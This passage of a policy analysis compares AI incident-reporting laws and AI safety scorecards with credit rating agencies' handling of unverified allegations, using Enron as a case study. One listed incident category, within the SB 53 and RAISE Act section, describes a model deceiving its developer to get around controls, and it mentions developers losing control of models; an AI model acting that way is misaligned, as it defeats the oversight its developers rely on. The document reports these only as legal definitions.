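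The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems built by the maker of the underlying model, as the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes. The Commission's powers under Articles 92 and 93 have applied only since August 2, 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

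The word "discovering" leaves room for delay, because a developer that is still investigating can argue that it has not discovered anything yet. New York's RAISE Act leaves much less room, because a developer cannot postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. The Act's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, or after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it did.

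The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed an earlier version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments became law on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version omits the third-party audit requirement and whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts.

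Both states ask for little certainty but a great deal of harm. An incident counts only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning a single event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
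- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face break-in, so it could qualify only under the last description, and lawyers could argue about whether it does. An assessor should not treat the lack of an official report as evidence that nothing serious happened.

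SB 53 also sets several standards of evidence for a single dispute. Suppose the employee in the earlier example, who says that a developer left failed tests out of a safety report, still works there and is responsible for managing serious risks. The employee only needs to believe "in good faith" that the information points to a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to use the company's anonymous reporting channel. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the same thing to be protected from retaliation for going to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

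If the company then fires the employee, a judge can grant a temporary order if there is "reasonable cause" to believe the company broke the law. To win the case, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the employee anyway. The company faces a higher standard partly because it has far better evidence of its own reasons than the employee does.

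The attorney general could separately sue a large developer for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But a statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Showing that a statement was false would therefore not be enough to prove a violation, just as it is not enough to prove deception.

SB 53 does not protect employees for disclosures to outside assessors or journalists. An employee who communicates with an evaluator such as METR, as Korbak did, would have to look for protection in other laws or in the evaluator's contract.

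| Rule | Who decides | Evidence required | Deadline | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Article 90, alerts | Scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk | None | The Commission may investigate |
| EU Article 92, evaluations | AI Office | Inadequate answers from the developer, or a systemic risk to investigate | None | The office or its experts test the model |
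| EU Article 93, measures | Commission | For risk reduction, a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | None | The developer must reduce the risk, or face a fine |
| EU Article 73, incidents | Supplier of a high-risk system | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one; suspicion if someone died | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Report to a national authority |
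| SB 53, incidents | Developer | "Discovering" an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report to the state; large developers risk a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report |
| SB 53, internal reports | Employee | Good-faith belief | None for the employee; monthly updates from the company | An anonymous channel and a response |
| SB 53, reports to authorities | Employee | "Reasonable cause to believe" | None | Protection from retaliation |
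| RAISE Act, incidents | Developer | A determination or a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent | Report to the state; large developers risk up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff compile the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns grades from A to F.

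The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, the day the reviewers received it. A single cut-off date treats the companies equally, but the grades soon go out of date. The Hugging Face break-in and the three firings became public after June 3, so neither affects OpenAI's current grade (a C in the Index's table, though the text gives C+). The methodology mentions no way to flag or reopen a grade between editions, which come out twice a year.

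The institute prefers companies' own documents to secondary reporting. It also uses news from "credible media outlets", but does not define "credible" or require a second source. It says it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. A developer that exaggerates its safety testing will therefore get credit for the exaggerated claims until someone finds out.

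The Index covers lawsuits mainly through an indicator on major safety incidents, which includes harms that AI products caused or allegedly caused. The entries include a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, a criminal investigation in Florida, several settled cases against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, and a $375 million verdict against Meta. The staff usually keep words like "alleging" and add the company's reply. But the methodology has no instruction for reviewers to weigh a complaint differently from a verdict. The Index says that "documented real-world harms" lowered some grades, and its examples include the Raine family's allegations.

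Hedges can also weaken between the evidence and the conclusion. The evidence sheet for Anthropic cites Washington Post reporting that the company's model Claude "may have been involved" in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and a military investigation was still under way. In the executive summary, this becomes "a reported link". With no new evidence, the conclusion, apparently about the same strike, describes AI in military decision-making as "reportedly contributing to mass civilian casualties". It is hard to tell whether the stronger wording affected the grade, because Anthropic still received the highest mark for current harms, a B-.

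The Index handles some disputed claims better. Its section on military use warns reviewers that the entries "differ in evidentiary strength", and it marks some US government allegations against the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba as disputed. Every section that relies on allegations could use the same labels.

Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not answer the institute's questionnaire, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Answering it is one of the ten indicators under information sharing, so not answering can lower a company's grade in that area. The methodology has no rule for what reviewers should infer from a missing response when they grade other areas. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence in general. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral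 and Z.ai, while others observed that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies either. All three received an F. The institute admits that it can be difficult to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters, so they can discount a weak lawsuit. But the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a reviewer did this or work out how much the Raine case lowered OpenAI's grade.

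Companies can supply information through the questionnaire, and the evidence sheets quote many of their public responses to accusations. But the methodology does not describe any stage where a company can see its evidence sheet or draft grade and point out errors before publication.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The fixed weights make it much easier to trace a score to its causes than the method used in the Future of Life Institute's Index, whose latest ratings are dated July 2026.

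Stelling and colleagues score each framework on what it commits a company to do, so a lawsuit or press report claiming that the company broke its commitments has no obvious place in the score. This protects developers from false accusations, but a company could break every promise in its framework and still score well. SaferAI's original aim was broader. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of how the ratings began, describes them as a measure of how well developers implement risk management, and allegations can be relevant to that.

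The two scorecards also overlap. The Index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though the Index's own reviewers do the grading. If both scorecards criticise the same framework, that is weaker confirmation than if they had worked independently.

### What private assessors can take from the law

The laws support asking questions, opening inquiries and making reports on weak evidence, but they usually require more evidence before anyone imposes a remedy or a penalty. An assessor who hears a specific and checkable allegation therefore has good precedents for asking the developer about it or opening an inquiry.

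The precedents are weaker for public warnings. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and an EU alert goes to a regulator, not to customers, so a false alarm does less harm than a mistaken notice of review would. Incident reports also usually come from the developer, which can base its "reasonable belief" on its own logs, while an outsider claiming the same belief will often have much less evidence.

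Regulators can also start from a suspicion because they have ways to resolve it. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and fine a developer that refuses. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine. A private assessor has no such powers, and a developer may have no way to appeal the assessor's rating. An assessor that downgraded developers on "reason to suspect" would be using the regulator's low starting threshold without the investigation and hearing that follow it.

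It is also too early to know how well the legal thresholds work. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Until then, outsiders have no official count of reports, let alone of mistaken ones. Credit rating agencies, which are private but must disclose their procedures under US law, have a much longer record.

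## How credit rating agencies handle unverified information and pending events

Credit rating agencies can attach a public warning to a rating while they find out more, before deciding whether to change it. The three largest agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, each use two kinds. An outlook indicates where a rating may go over the next year or two. Agencies also issue notices of review, which each calls by its own name, in response to specific events. These cover a shorter period.

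### S&P's thresholds

S&P Global Ratings' *Use Of CreditWatch And Outlooks* (2009, reviewed and republished in 2016) gives a numerical threshold for each warning. S&P assigns a borrower a positive or negative outlook if it thinks an event or trend has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to a rating action, generally within two years for investment-grade borrowers and one year for speculative-grade borrowers, whose finances are more volatile.

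The rating reflects what S&P thinks is most likely to happen, and the outlook shows which way the rating may go if something else happens. A company with fast-growing profits can therefore have a stable outlook if S&P doubts that the growth will last.

S&P places a rating under review, on a list called CreditWatch, when it sees at least a 50% chance of changing the rating within 90 days. Usually S&P needs more information because of an event such as a merger, a referendum or a regulator's decision. It also uses CreditWatch when a borrower's performance has clearly changed but the effect on the rating is still unclear, and when new rating criteria require it to re-examine a whole sector. The announcement gives the likely direction of the change and, where appropriate, the range of ratings S&P considers possible.

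Occasionally an event raises so much doubt about a borrower that S&P lists the rating without first working out whether the chance of a change reaches one in two. Serious allegations often qualify, because nobody can yet say how likely they are to be true. S&P doesn't define how much uncertainty is enough, so this exception leaves a lot to its judgement, but it warns that not every surprising development justifies a listing.

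When it is unclear whether a rating would rise or fall, S&P labels the listing "developing". Its example is a company that discloses merger talks with several possible buyers. A strong buyer might raise the company's rating, and a heavily indebted one might lower it.

S&P normally finishes a CreditWatch review within 90 days, but a review can take longer if an event is still pending or information is missing. In that case, S&P generally publishes interim updates with its current assessment. The criteria set no maximum length for a listing, so it can last as long as the event remains unresolved.

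If S&P is certain that a rating should change but not by how much, it immediately moves the rating to the level that best fits the available information and puts the new rating on CreditWatch. Suppose a borrower rated BBB loses its largest customer, and S&P is sure that BBB is now too high but can't yet choose between BB+ and BB−. It would cut the rating to its best current estimate and continue the review. If S&P already has all the information it needs, it can change the rating without using CreditWatch. It says that delaying a change just to issue a warning first would be a disservice to investors.

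This is a good rule for any assessor, because one that has proved a safety claim false has no reason to delay rejecting it while it checks others it suspects are false.

S&P Global Ratings' current definitions (2025) describe outlooks and CreditWatch in much the same way but don't repeat the one-in-three and one-in-two figures.

### Moody's reviews and Fitch's rating watches

Moody's and Fitch describe the same kind of notice without giving a minimum probability. Moody's puts a rating on review when a change may be warranted in the near term but the agency needs more information or analysis to decide (*Rating Symbols and Definitions*, November 2023). A Fitch Rating Watch means a "heightened probability" of a change (*Rating Definitions*, 2024).

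| Agency | Notice of review | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Outlook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P | CreditWatch | At least a one-in-two chance of a change within 90 days, or an event too uncertain to score | Normally up to 90 days; longer for pending events | At least a one-in-three chance of a rating action, over up to two years (one year for speculative grade) |
| Moody's | Review | A change may be warranted soon, but more information or analysis is needed | Usually 30 to 90 days; sometimes 90 to 180 or more for pending events | A higher likelihood of a change over the medium term |
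| Fitch | Rating Watch | A "heightened probability" of a change | Usually short; Fitch must normally review it and publish the result every six months | The likely direction over one to two years |

Fitch makes an exception to its six-month rule when it already knows what it will do to a rating if a particular event occurs, such as a shareholder vote. It can skip the six-month review if it has said publicly that the watch will end with that event and nothing else important changes. It must still review the rating every year.

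Fitch also has a rule for several weak warning signs at once. It may change a borrower's outlook when it has identified a series of possible events, none of which would justify a watch alone, but which together make a rating change more likely. An AI assessor that has heard several unrelated complaints about a developer is in a similar position. (The complaints do need to be unrelated. Five people repeating one rumour are a single warning sign.)

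Moody's has separate words for two ways of leaving a rating unchanged. It issues a "confirmation" when a review ends without a change. It issues an "affirmation" for a rating that was not under review, generally to show that it has seen a public development and doesn't think it directly affects the rating. Without an affirmation, readers can't tell whether an agency has considered the news and dismissed it or hasn't noticed it.

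### How often a warning ends in a rating change

Moody's reports that about one-third of borrowers with a negative outlook have been downgraded within 18 months, and that about the same share of those with a positive outlook have been upgraded. More than half of reviews have ended in the expected change. About 90% of ratings given a stable outlook stayed the same for the following year. Moody's describes these figures only as historical, without saying how many ratings or which years they cover, so they are rough guides at best.

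Even so, they show that readers shouldn't treat every review notice as a downgrade. If only slightly over half of reviews end in the expected change, that assumption will often be wrong.

If an agency followed S&P's rule and gave negative outlooks only to borrowers with at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade, more than a third of those borrowers should end up downgraded, because some would have a much higher chance than the minimum. Moody's average of about a third would be a little low for such an agency, although the periods differ and Moody's never adopted the rule.

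These percentages are weak evidence that the agencies' warnings are accurate, because the same agency issues the warning and decides whether to change the rating. An agency could get a perfect record by downgrading every borrower it had put on review, whether or not the borrower deserved it. A stricter test would be whether borrowers under review later default more often than similar borrowers not under review.

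Investors react when an agency puts a bond on watch, before it decides whether to change the rating. *Do credit rating agencies provide valuable information* (Binici and Hutchison, 2018) studied the price of credit default swaps on government bonds. These contracts pay out if the borrower defaults, so they become more expensive as investors grow more worried. Prices reacted most to a rating change when the bond had a stable outlook, and least to a downgrade when the bond was already on watch. Binici and Hutchison conclude that investors had largely expected those downgrades, and that prices had already adjusted when the agency announced the watch.

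So a notice of review can do much of a downgrade's damage in advance. In the earlier worked example, raising the harm assigned to a mistaken notice from 10 to 25 would lift the threshold from 20% to about 38%. The study doesn't show how large the increase should be, because the watches it covers were on government debt and ended in downgrades. Investors may react less to a watch they expect the agency to lift.

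### Committees, replies and withdrawals

At all three agencies, a committee decides the rating, normally after an analyst presents the case. Fitch Ratings calls its ratings a collective work product for which no individual is solely responsible. Deciding by committee makes it harder for a borrower to influence the rating by winning over or intimidating one analyst, and it means somebody who didn't build the case has to find it convincing. Committees have a lot of discretion. Moody's publishes scorecards with approximate weights for each factor, but lets each committee decide how much a factor matters for a particular borrower, so the final rating can fall outside the range the scorecard indicates.

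Before publication, Fitch gives every borrower, even one that refused to take part in the rating, a chance to comment on the rating and the research behind it. The borrower can use this to correct mistakes, but Fitch does not need its consent to publish.

Credit rating agencies do not verify all the information they rely on. S&P Global Ratings says it uses sources it believes to be reliable, but that it performs no audit and "undertakes no duty of due diligence or independent verification". Fitch goes further, saying it conducts a reasonable investigation of the facts it relies on and seeks reasonable verification from independent sources where they exist. The extent of its checks depends on the borrower, the country, its access to management and whether someone else has already checked the facts. Fitch relies on auditors for financial statements and on lawyers for legal matters, and holds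 the borrower responsible for the accuracy of what it supplies. If a company's audited accounts are misleading, as Enron's were, its rating will probably be misleading too.

A credit rating rests largely on information provided by the borrower and its advisers, so it is not a verified finding. An AI assessor can't justify publishing unverified information as fact by pointing out that credit agencies take borrowers' figures on trust.

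If an agency no longer has enough information to form an opinion, it can withdraw the rating. Fitch then publishes the current rating, any outlook or watch attached to it, and the reason for withdrawing. It forbids its analysts to use a withdrawal to avoid a downgrade. It tries to update the rating first, though it admits that this may be impossible when it is withdrawing for lack of information. It also tries to resolve any watch by the time it withdraws.

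The U.S. Code also requires credit rating agencies to include withdrawn ratings in the performance statistics they publish. Otherwise, an agency could withdraw a rating shortly before the borrower defaulted and leave the failure out of its record.

### Tips and outside information under US law

Two provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, cover information that a credit rating agency receives from outside. They apply to agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

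Under Section 934, now 15 U.S.C. 78o-7(u), a rating agency must refer a third party's tip to "the appropriate law enforcement or regulatory authorities" if it finds the tip credible and the tip alleges that a company whose securities it rates "has committed or is committing a material violation of law". The duty covers only violations on which no federal or state court has ruled, and it does not require the agency "to verify the accuracy of the information".

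Under Section 935, now 15 U.S.C. 78o-7(v), an agency producing a rating must consider information about an issuer (the borrower) that it already has, or that it receives "from a source other than the issuer or underwriter", if it finds that information "credible and potentially significant to a rating decision". An underwriter is a bank that helps to sell the borrower's securities. Section 935 doesn't mention verification, so it neither requires an agency to check outside information nor excuses it from doing so.

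Both duties therefore begin when the agency finds the information credible, which may be long before anyone has proved it. Suppose an engineer tells an agency that a manufacturer has been hiding fatal defects from regulators, and sends internal test reports that look genuine. The agency must pass the tip on, even if it can't confirm that the reports are real. If the defects could be costly enough to matter, it must also consider the tip when it next rates the manufacturer, though it doesn't have to lower the rating.

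The low bar for referrals makes sense for the same reasons as the EU's low bar for alerts about AI models. The recipient can investigate, and a mistaken referral is usually less public than a mistaken downgrade.

The weakness of both provisions is that the agency decides what is credible. Neither section defines the word or requires the agency to record its reasons, so an agency that wants to keep a paying client can dismiss a tip as not credible. The SEC has limited power to correct this, because the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. But it can act against an agency that materially violates its own published procedures when issuing a rating, so a written procedure for handling tips could be more enforceable than the general duty to consider them.

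The same law requires the SEC to make agencies publish a form with each rating that describes how reliable the underlying data were and whether the agency lacked access to important documents. The form must also identify the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved false, and show the effect of each. For an AI assessor, one such assumption might be that the developer handed over all its test results. If a former employee later alleged that it hadn't, readers would already know how much the allegation, if true, would affect the rating.

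### The EU rule on rating information

The European Union (2024) regulates the quality of the information behind a rating more directly. Article 8 of its regulation on credit rating agencies requires them to analyse thoroughly all the relevant information available to them. They must also take all necessary measures to ensure that the information they use is "of sufficient quality and from reliable sources". The article doesn't define "reliable", and it doesn't require agencies to verify each fact.

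An agency can satisfy both the American rule against ignoring credible outsiders and the European rule against relying on poor information. When it receives a tip, it can look for better evidence and base the rating on what it finds. This is harder when nobody can confirm a credible tip, because the agency might have to consider it under US law and still be unable to base a European rating on it.

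The EU restricts what rating agencies can say publicly about possible changes to a rating, but only for governments' ratings. Outside the formal rating announcement and its accompanying reports, an agency may not base such comments on inside information that the government hasn't agreed to release. The restriction doesn't apply if the information is already generally accessible or the government has no legitimate reason to withhold consent. The rule is stricter for these comments than for formal decisions, presumably because a comment can move markets without a committee having examined the evidence.

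If a borrower didn't ask for its rating, the agency must also state prominently whether the borrower took part and whether the agency had access to its accounts, management and other relevant internal documents. Agencies must review ratings at least once a year, or at least every six months for governments, and give full reasons when they discontinue one. They must state in each rating that it is an opinion and that people should rely on it only to a limited degree.

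### A merger from announcement to resolution

Suppose a manufacturer rated B, well inside speculative grade, announces that it is talking to several possible buyers. S&P can't tell whether a sale would strengthen or weaken the company, so it may list the rating on CreditWatch as developing.

A month later the manufacturer signs an agreement with a buyer rated BBB. If S&P expects the combined company to be stronger than the manufacturer is now, it changes the listing to positive. It publishes the range of ratings it thinks possible, which could be several steps above the current one.

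The manufacturer's bonds need a separate decision. If the buyer will repay them when the deal closes, there is no need to warn that their rating may change. But S&P Global Ratings leaves bonds off CreditWatch for this reason only if it is "virtually certain" that the borrower will repay them. A statement that the buyer intends to offer repayment isn't enough, since some bondholders might decline. S&P looks for money that the buyer has already set aside, either as cash or as a committed loan from a bank rated at least as highly as the company being bought. An AI assessor could treat developers' promises the same way and count a plan to hire ten safety researchers as much weaker evidence than ten signed contracts.

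Now the competition regulator opens an inquiry that will take eight months. S&P would keep the notice in place and generally publish interim updates, because it names mergers as a typical reason for a listing to run longer. It would do this even though its one-in-two test, read literally, no longer supports the notice, since the rating is unlikely to change within 90 days. Fitch would normally publish a review after six months, unless it had already said what it would do once the regulator decided.

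If the regulator approves the deal and it closes, S&P raises the rating and ends the listing. The change can be large. In March 2026, S&P reported raising SPX Flow, an American capital goods company, six steps from B to BBB after ITT acquired it (S&P Global Ratings, 2026). If the regulator blocks the deal, S&P will probably affirm the old rating, unless the failed sale has weakened the company.

An agency's final decision after a pending event can be narrow, as it was for Bombardier, the Canadian aircraft maker. *Fitch Downgrades Bombardier's Sr. Unsecured Notes to 'CCC'/'RR4'* (Fitch Ratings, 2020) reports that Bombardier completed a loan of up to $1 billion, which gave the new lenders first claim on some of its aviation inventory and on money that customers owed it. Holders of its unsecured notes could therefore expect to recover less if the company defaulted. Fitch, which had the notes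 on Rating Watch Negative, cut them from CCC+ to CCC and ended the watch, but left its rating of the company itself at CCC.

### The chance of a rating change and the chance that an allegation is true

S&P's thresholds measure how likely a rating is to change, which can be very different from how likely an allegation is to be true. Let a be the probability that the allegation is true, t the probability of a rating change if it is true, and f the probability of a change if it is false. Then

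probability of a rating change = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

S&P would not issue a warning over a 90% likely allegation that a large company underpaid a small tax bill if the allegation, even if true, had only a 5% chance of affecting the rating. Since a false allegation would have no effect, the probability of a rating change would be 4.5%.

Suppose an allegation of accounting fraud is only 30% likely to be true. A downgrade is 95% likely if the allegation is true, and may still be 40% likely if it is false, because frightened lenders can refuse to renew the company's loans. The probability of a downgrade is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4, or about 57%, which is enough for S&P to list the company on CreditWatch without believing the allegation.

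AI safety ratings differ from credit ratings because a false allegation doesn't usually make a model more dangerous. An inquiry might uncover some other problem, but f will generally be close to zero. If f is zero and a true allegation would lead to a downgrade 80% of the time, the allegation must be at least 62.5% likely to be true for the chance of a downgrade to reach one in two. An AI assessor that used S&P's one-in-two threshold for its own notices of review would therefore need far stronger evidence than the 20% likelihood in the worked example calls for, and it would not tell readers about many allegations under review that they ought to know about. S&P's exception for events too uncertain to score is a closer precedent for these cases.

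## Why credit downgrades came late

Enron, an American energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, then the largest corporate bankruptcy in US history. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had all rated it investment grade until four days earlier. All three had told investors by late October that Enron's rating might fall, but they lowered it only in small steps as the company collapsed.

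*Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, gives the fullest account of what the rating agencies did. The committee's staff interviewed analysts from all three agencies. The analysts also testified at a hearing in March 2002, recorded in the committee's *Rating the Raters* (2002).

### Enron's last seven weeks

At the start of October 2001, Moody's rated Enron Baa1, and S&P and Fitch rated it BBB+, both three steps above junk. Early that month an Enron official phoned Moody's and S&P to warn them of a $1 billion write-down on bad investments and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. He described the equity reduction only as an accounting adjustment, and neither agency got a clear explanation of it.

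| Date (2001) | What became known | What the agencies did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 16–17 | Enron announces the write-down. The Wall Street Journal reports that partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, hid losses and debt | Moody's puts its Baa1 rating on review |
| October 22–25 | Enron reveals an SEC inquiry, Fastow resigns, and Enron draws on its emergency credit | S&P keeps BBB+ with a negative outlook; Fitch puts its BBB+ on Rating Watch Negative |
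| October 29–November 5 | Enron's access to cash keeps shrinking | Moody's cuts one step to Baa2, S&P one step to BBB, Fitch two steps to BBB− |
| November 8–9 | Enron corrects four and a half years of accounts, removing about $500 million of earnings, and announces a merger with its rival Dynegy | Moody's cuts to Baa3 and S&P to BBB−, one step above junk; Fitch changes its watch from negative to evolving |
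| November 19–20 | Enron discloses that S&P's latest cut triggered a demand for $690 million | S&P reaffirms BBB− |
| November 28 | The merger falls apart | Moody's cuts to B2, S&P to B−, Fitch to CC |

The rating agencies reacted mostly to Enron's shortage of cash. When Moody's cut Enron's rating on October 29, its press release mentioned neither the SEC inquiry nor the possibility of fraud. Fitch mentioned the inquiry a week later but still credited Enron's main businesses with "strong, predictable performance", even though the partnerships might have made that performance look better than it was.

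S&P went further and reassured the public. On November 2, Ronald Barone, the managing director who oversaw its work on Enron, said on a public conference call that S&P had "a great deal of confidence there are no more surprises to come". Enron corrected its accounts six days later. Barone conceded at the hearing that Enron's managers had told him they didn't know what else was out there.

S&P wanted proof before it would accept bad news about Enron, but it repeated reassurances from managers who admitted they hadn't finished looking into the problems. An assessor that requires strong evidence for an accusation should require equally strong evidence before publicly dismissing one. Other people also rely on an assessor's reassurances. The committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, recalled that a Wall Street analyst had defended his advice to buy Enron shares partly by citing the rating agencies'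 confidence.

The rating agencies may have downgraded late because they demanded too much proof, asked too few questions, preferred stable ratings, or wanted to protect their fees. These causes are easy to confuse because any of them could delay a downgrade, but they need different fixes. Lowering the standard of proof, for example, will do little to help an agency that never asks for the documents.

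### Allegations that analysts did not pursue

Moody's and S&P told the committee's staff that they did not want to render judgment until they had all the facts, and that the Wall Street Journal's revelations were just allegations. The staff's central criticism was that the analysts "seemed unwilling to distinguish between rendering judgment and asking probing questions".

The analysts asked Enron to explain the partnerships. Enron's officials said they didn't know the details, and the analysts did not press further, even after the SEC had opened an inquiry and Fastow had resigned. The analysts were right that a newspaper report did not prove fraud, but asking for an explanation accuses nobody, and by the worked thresholds for an AI assessor, even a 2% chance that the report was true would have justified it.

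Some of the answers were in public documents. A footnote in Enron's annual report for 2000 described deals with partnerships run by a senior officer of the company, in language so obscure that Moody's and Fitch admitted they hadn't fully understood it. S&P's analysts assumed it referred to partnerships they already knew about. They could have checked Enron's proxy statement, a document that companies send to shareholders before a vote. It identified Fastow as the general partner of a partnership called LJM2. Enron filed it in March 2001, more than six months before the Journal's story, but S&P's analysts told the staff that they did not read Enron's proxy statements.

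The agencies also gave up on information they had asked for. Trading was Enron's most profitable business, but the company's accounts combined it with other activities, so outsiders couldn't tell how well it was doing. Moody's chief credit officer called a breakdown by business "fundamental" to judging a company's credit. When the agencies asked for one, Enron said it did not have that detail. The staff thought this was either untrue or a sign of a company in trouble, since managers need to know how each business is performing.

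All three agencies accepted Enron's refusal to supply the trading figures. Each could have withdrawn its rating for lack of information, but none raised the possibility with Enron. The threat would have been strong, because Enron's trading depended on an investment-grade rating. Barone told the hearing that S&P would have withdrawn the rating if it had known then what it knew later. But S&P already knew about the refusal in 2001, and the agencies didn't need to verify it because they had seen it themselves.

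The delay therefore seems to have come more from a failure to inquire than from too high a standard of proof. S&P could have kept its standard and found documentary evidence in Enron's proxy statement that the company was doing business with its own chief financial officer. If it had instead lowered its standard without inquiring further, it would have been downgrading Enron based on a newspaper article.

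### The merger that held up the rating

From November 9, all three agencies kept Enron at investment grade solely because they expected Dynegy to buy it. Moody's came closest to downgrading the company sooner. Around November 8, its rating committee decided to cut Enron's rating to Ba2, the second-highest junk grade, because the draft merger terms made it too easy for Dynegy and the banks financing the deal to walk away. Enron told Moody's that the terms were changing, so Moody's held back its press release.

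Senior figures at Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase then called Moody's, and the banks and Dynegy agreed to tighter terms. Moody's gave Enron a rating of Baa3. John Diaz, a Moody's managing director, testified at the Senate hearing that the new terms, not the calls, had changed the decision. That may well be true, but the banks had a lot to lose if Enron failed, and they had access to Moody's that Enron's smaller investors did not.

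Under questioning, Diaz agreed that the rating had rested on three expectations: that the merger would bring in enough money for Enron to survive, that it would go through, and that the combined company would be investment grade. Senator Robert Bennett replied that if any one of these failed, "the whole thing collapses". If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. (They were probably linked, which would make it higher.)

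Barone said S&P had thought the merger's chances were much better than even, and would have lowered the rating if they had been only 50/50. That was the wrong test for a credit rating, because a borrower that will probably be fine can still have a very high risk of default. Suppose the merger had a 70% chance, and that Enron would default without it. Enron would then have had a 30% chance of defaulting within weeks. According to figures in the staff report, bonds rated B, well into junk, had a 35% chance of defaulting over fifteen years.

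Fitch's written commentary was more informative than its grade. On November 9, Fitch warned that it expected to cut Enron to a highly speculative grade if the merger ended, and on November 21 it called Enron's finances "untenable" without a merger. The commentary made clear that the rating depended on the merger, which investors could not tell from the BBB− alone.

### The preference for stable ratings

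Agencies also delay on purpose. Ray McDaniel, then president of Moody's, told CFO magazine that investors and borrowers both value stable ratings, and that hasty rating changes can do damage because so many people act on them. Pension funds that have to sell a bond after a downgrade don't want the agency to reverse it two months later.

Several studies have tried to measure the drawbacks of this preference for stable ratings. In *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004), Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken compared agencies' ratings with statistical models that used companies' financial data to predict default. They found that part of the ratings' stability came from the agencies' focus on long-term risk. A larger part came from the agencies' tendency to leave a rating alone until it was well out of line with the model, and then to correct only some of the difference. In a 2006 follow-up,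 Altman and Rijken estimated that this approach delayed downgrades by a little over half a year and upgrades by more than nine months, compared with a model that predicted default within one year.

Gunter Löffler's *Avoiding the Rating Bounce* (2005) used a mathematical model to simulate an agency that changes a rating only when it is unlikely to reverse the change soon afterwards. Like real ratings, the simulated ratings changed rarely and lagged behind the borrower's true risk, and one downgrade was often followed by another. In some cases the policy lost more information than checking borrowers only twice a year would have.

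A rule against reversals in effect sets a high standard of proof. An agency that wants to reverse no more than one in ten of its downgrades has to be about 90% sure, on average, that each will last. That standard might be reasonable for pension funds with strict rules about what they can hold, but it makes much less sense for someone deciding whether to buy Enron's bonds that week.

Richard Cantor and Christopher Mann, researchers at Moody's, compared the company's ratings with ratings inferred from bond prices. The price-based ratings were better at identifying companies that would default soon, but they changed far more often, and many of the changes soon reversed. Moody's had an interest in showing that its slower ratings were worth having, but the finding is plausible because bond prices also move for reasons unrelated to the particular borrower.

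If ratings had to be slow to be stable, faster ratings would be more volatile. Mei Cheng and Monica Neamtiu (2009) tested this by comparing ratings from before and after the political pressure that followed Enron. Ratings became timelier, more accurate and less volatile. Cheng and Neamtiu took this as support for the criticism that the agencies had not been making their best effort before, or had avoided downgrades that would upset their clients. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Companies also had to disclose more after Enron, including details of off-balance-sheet deals, which would have made any analyst's job easier.

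### Who pays for the rating

According to the committee's staff, rating agencies usually charged a company 0.02% or 0.03% of the amount it borrowed, which is $200,000 or $300,000 on a $1 billion bond. The staff doubted that these fees explained the Enron ratings. Companies needed ratings and had only three big agencies to choose from, so an agency had little reason to fear losing a client.

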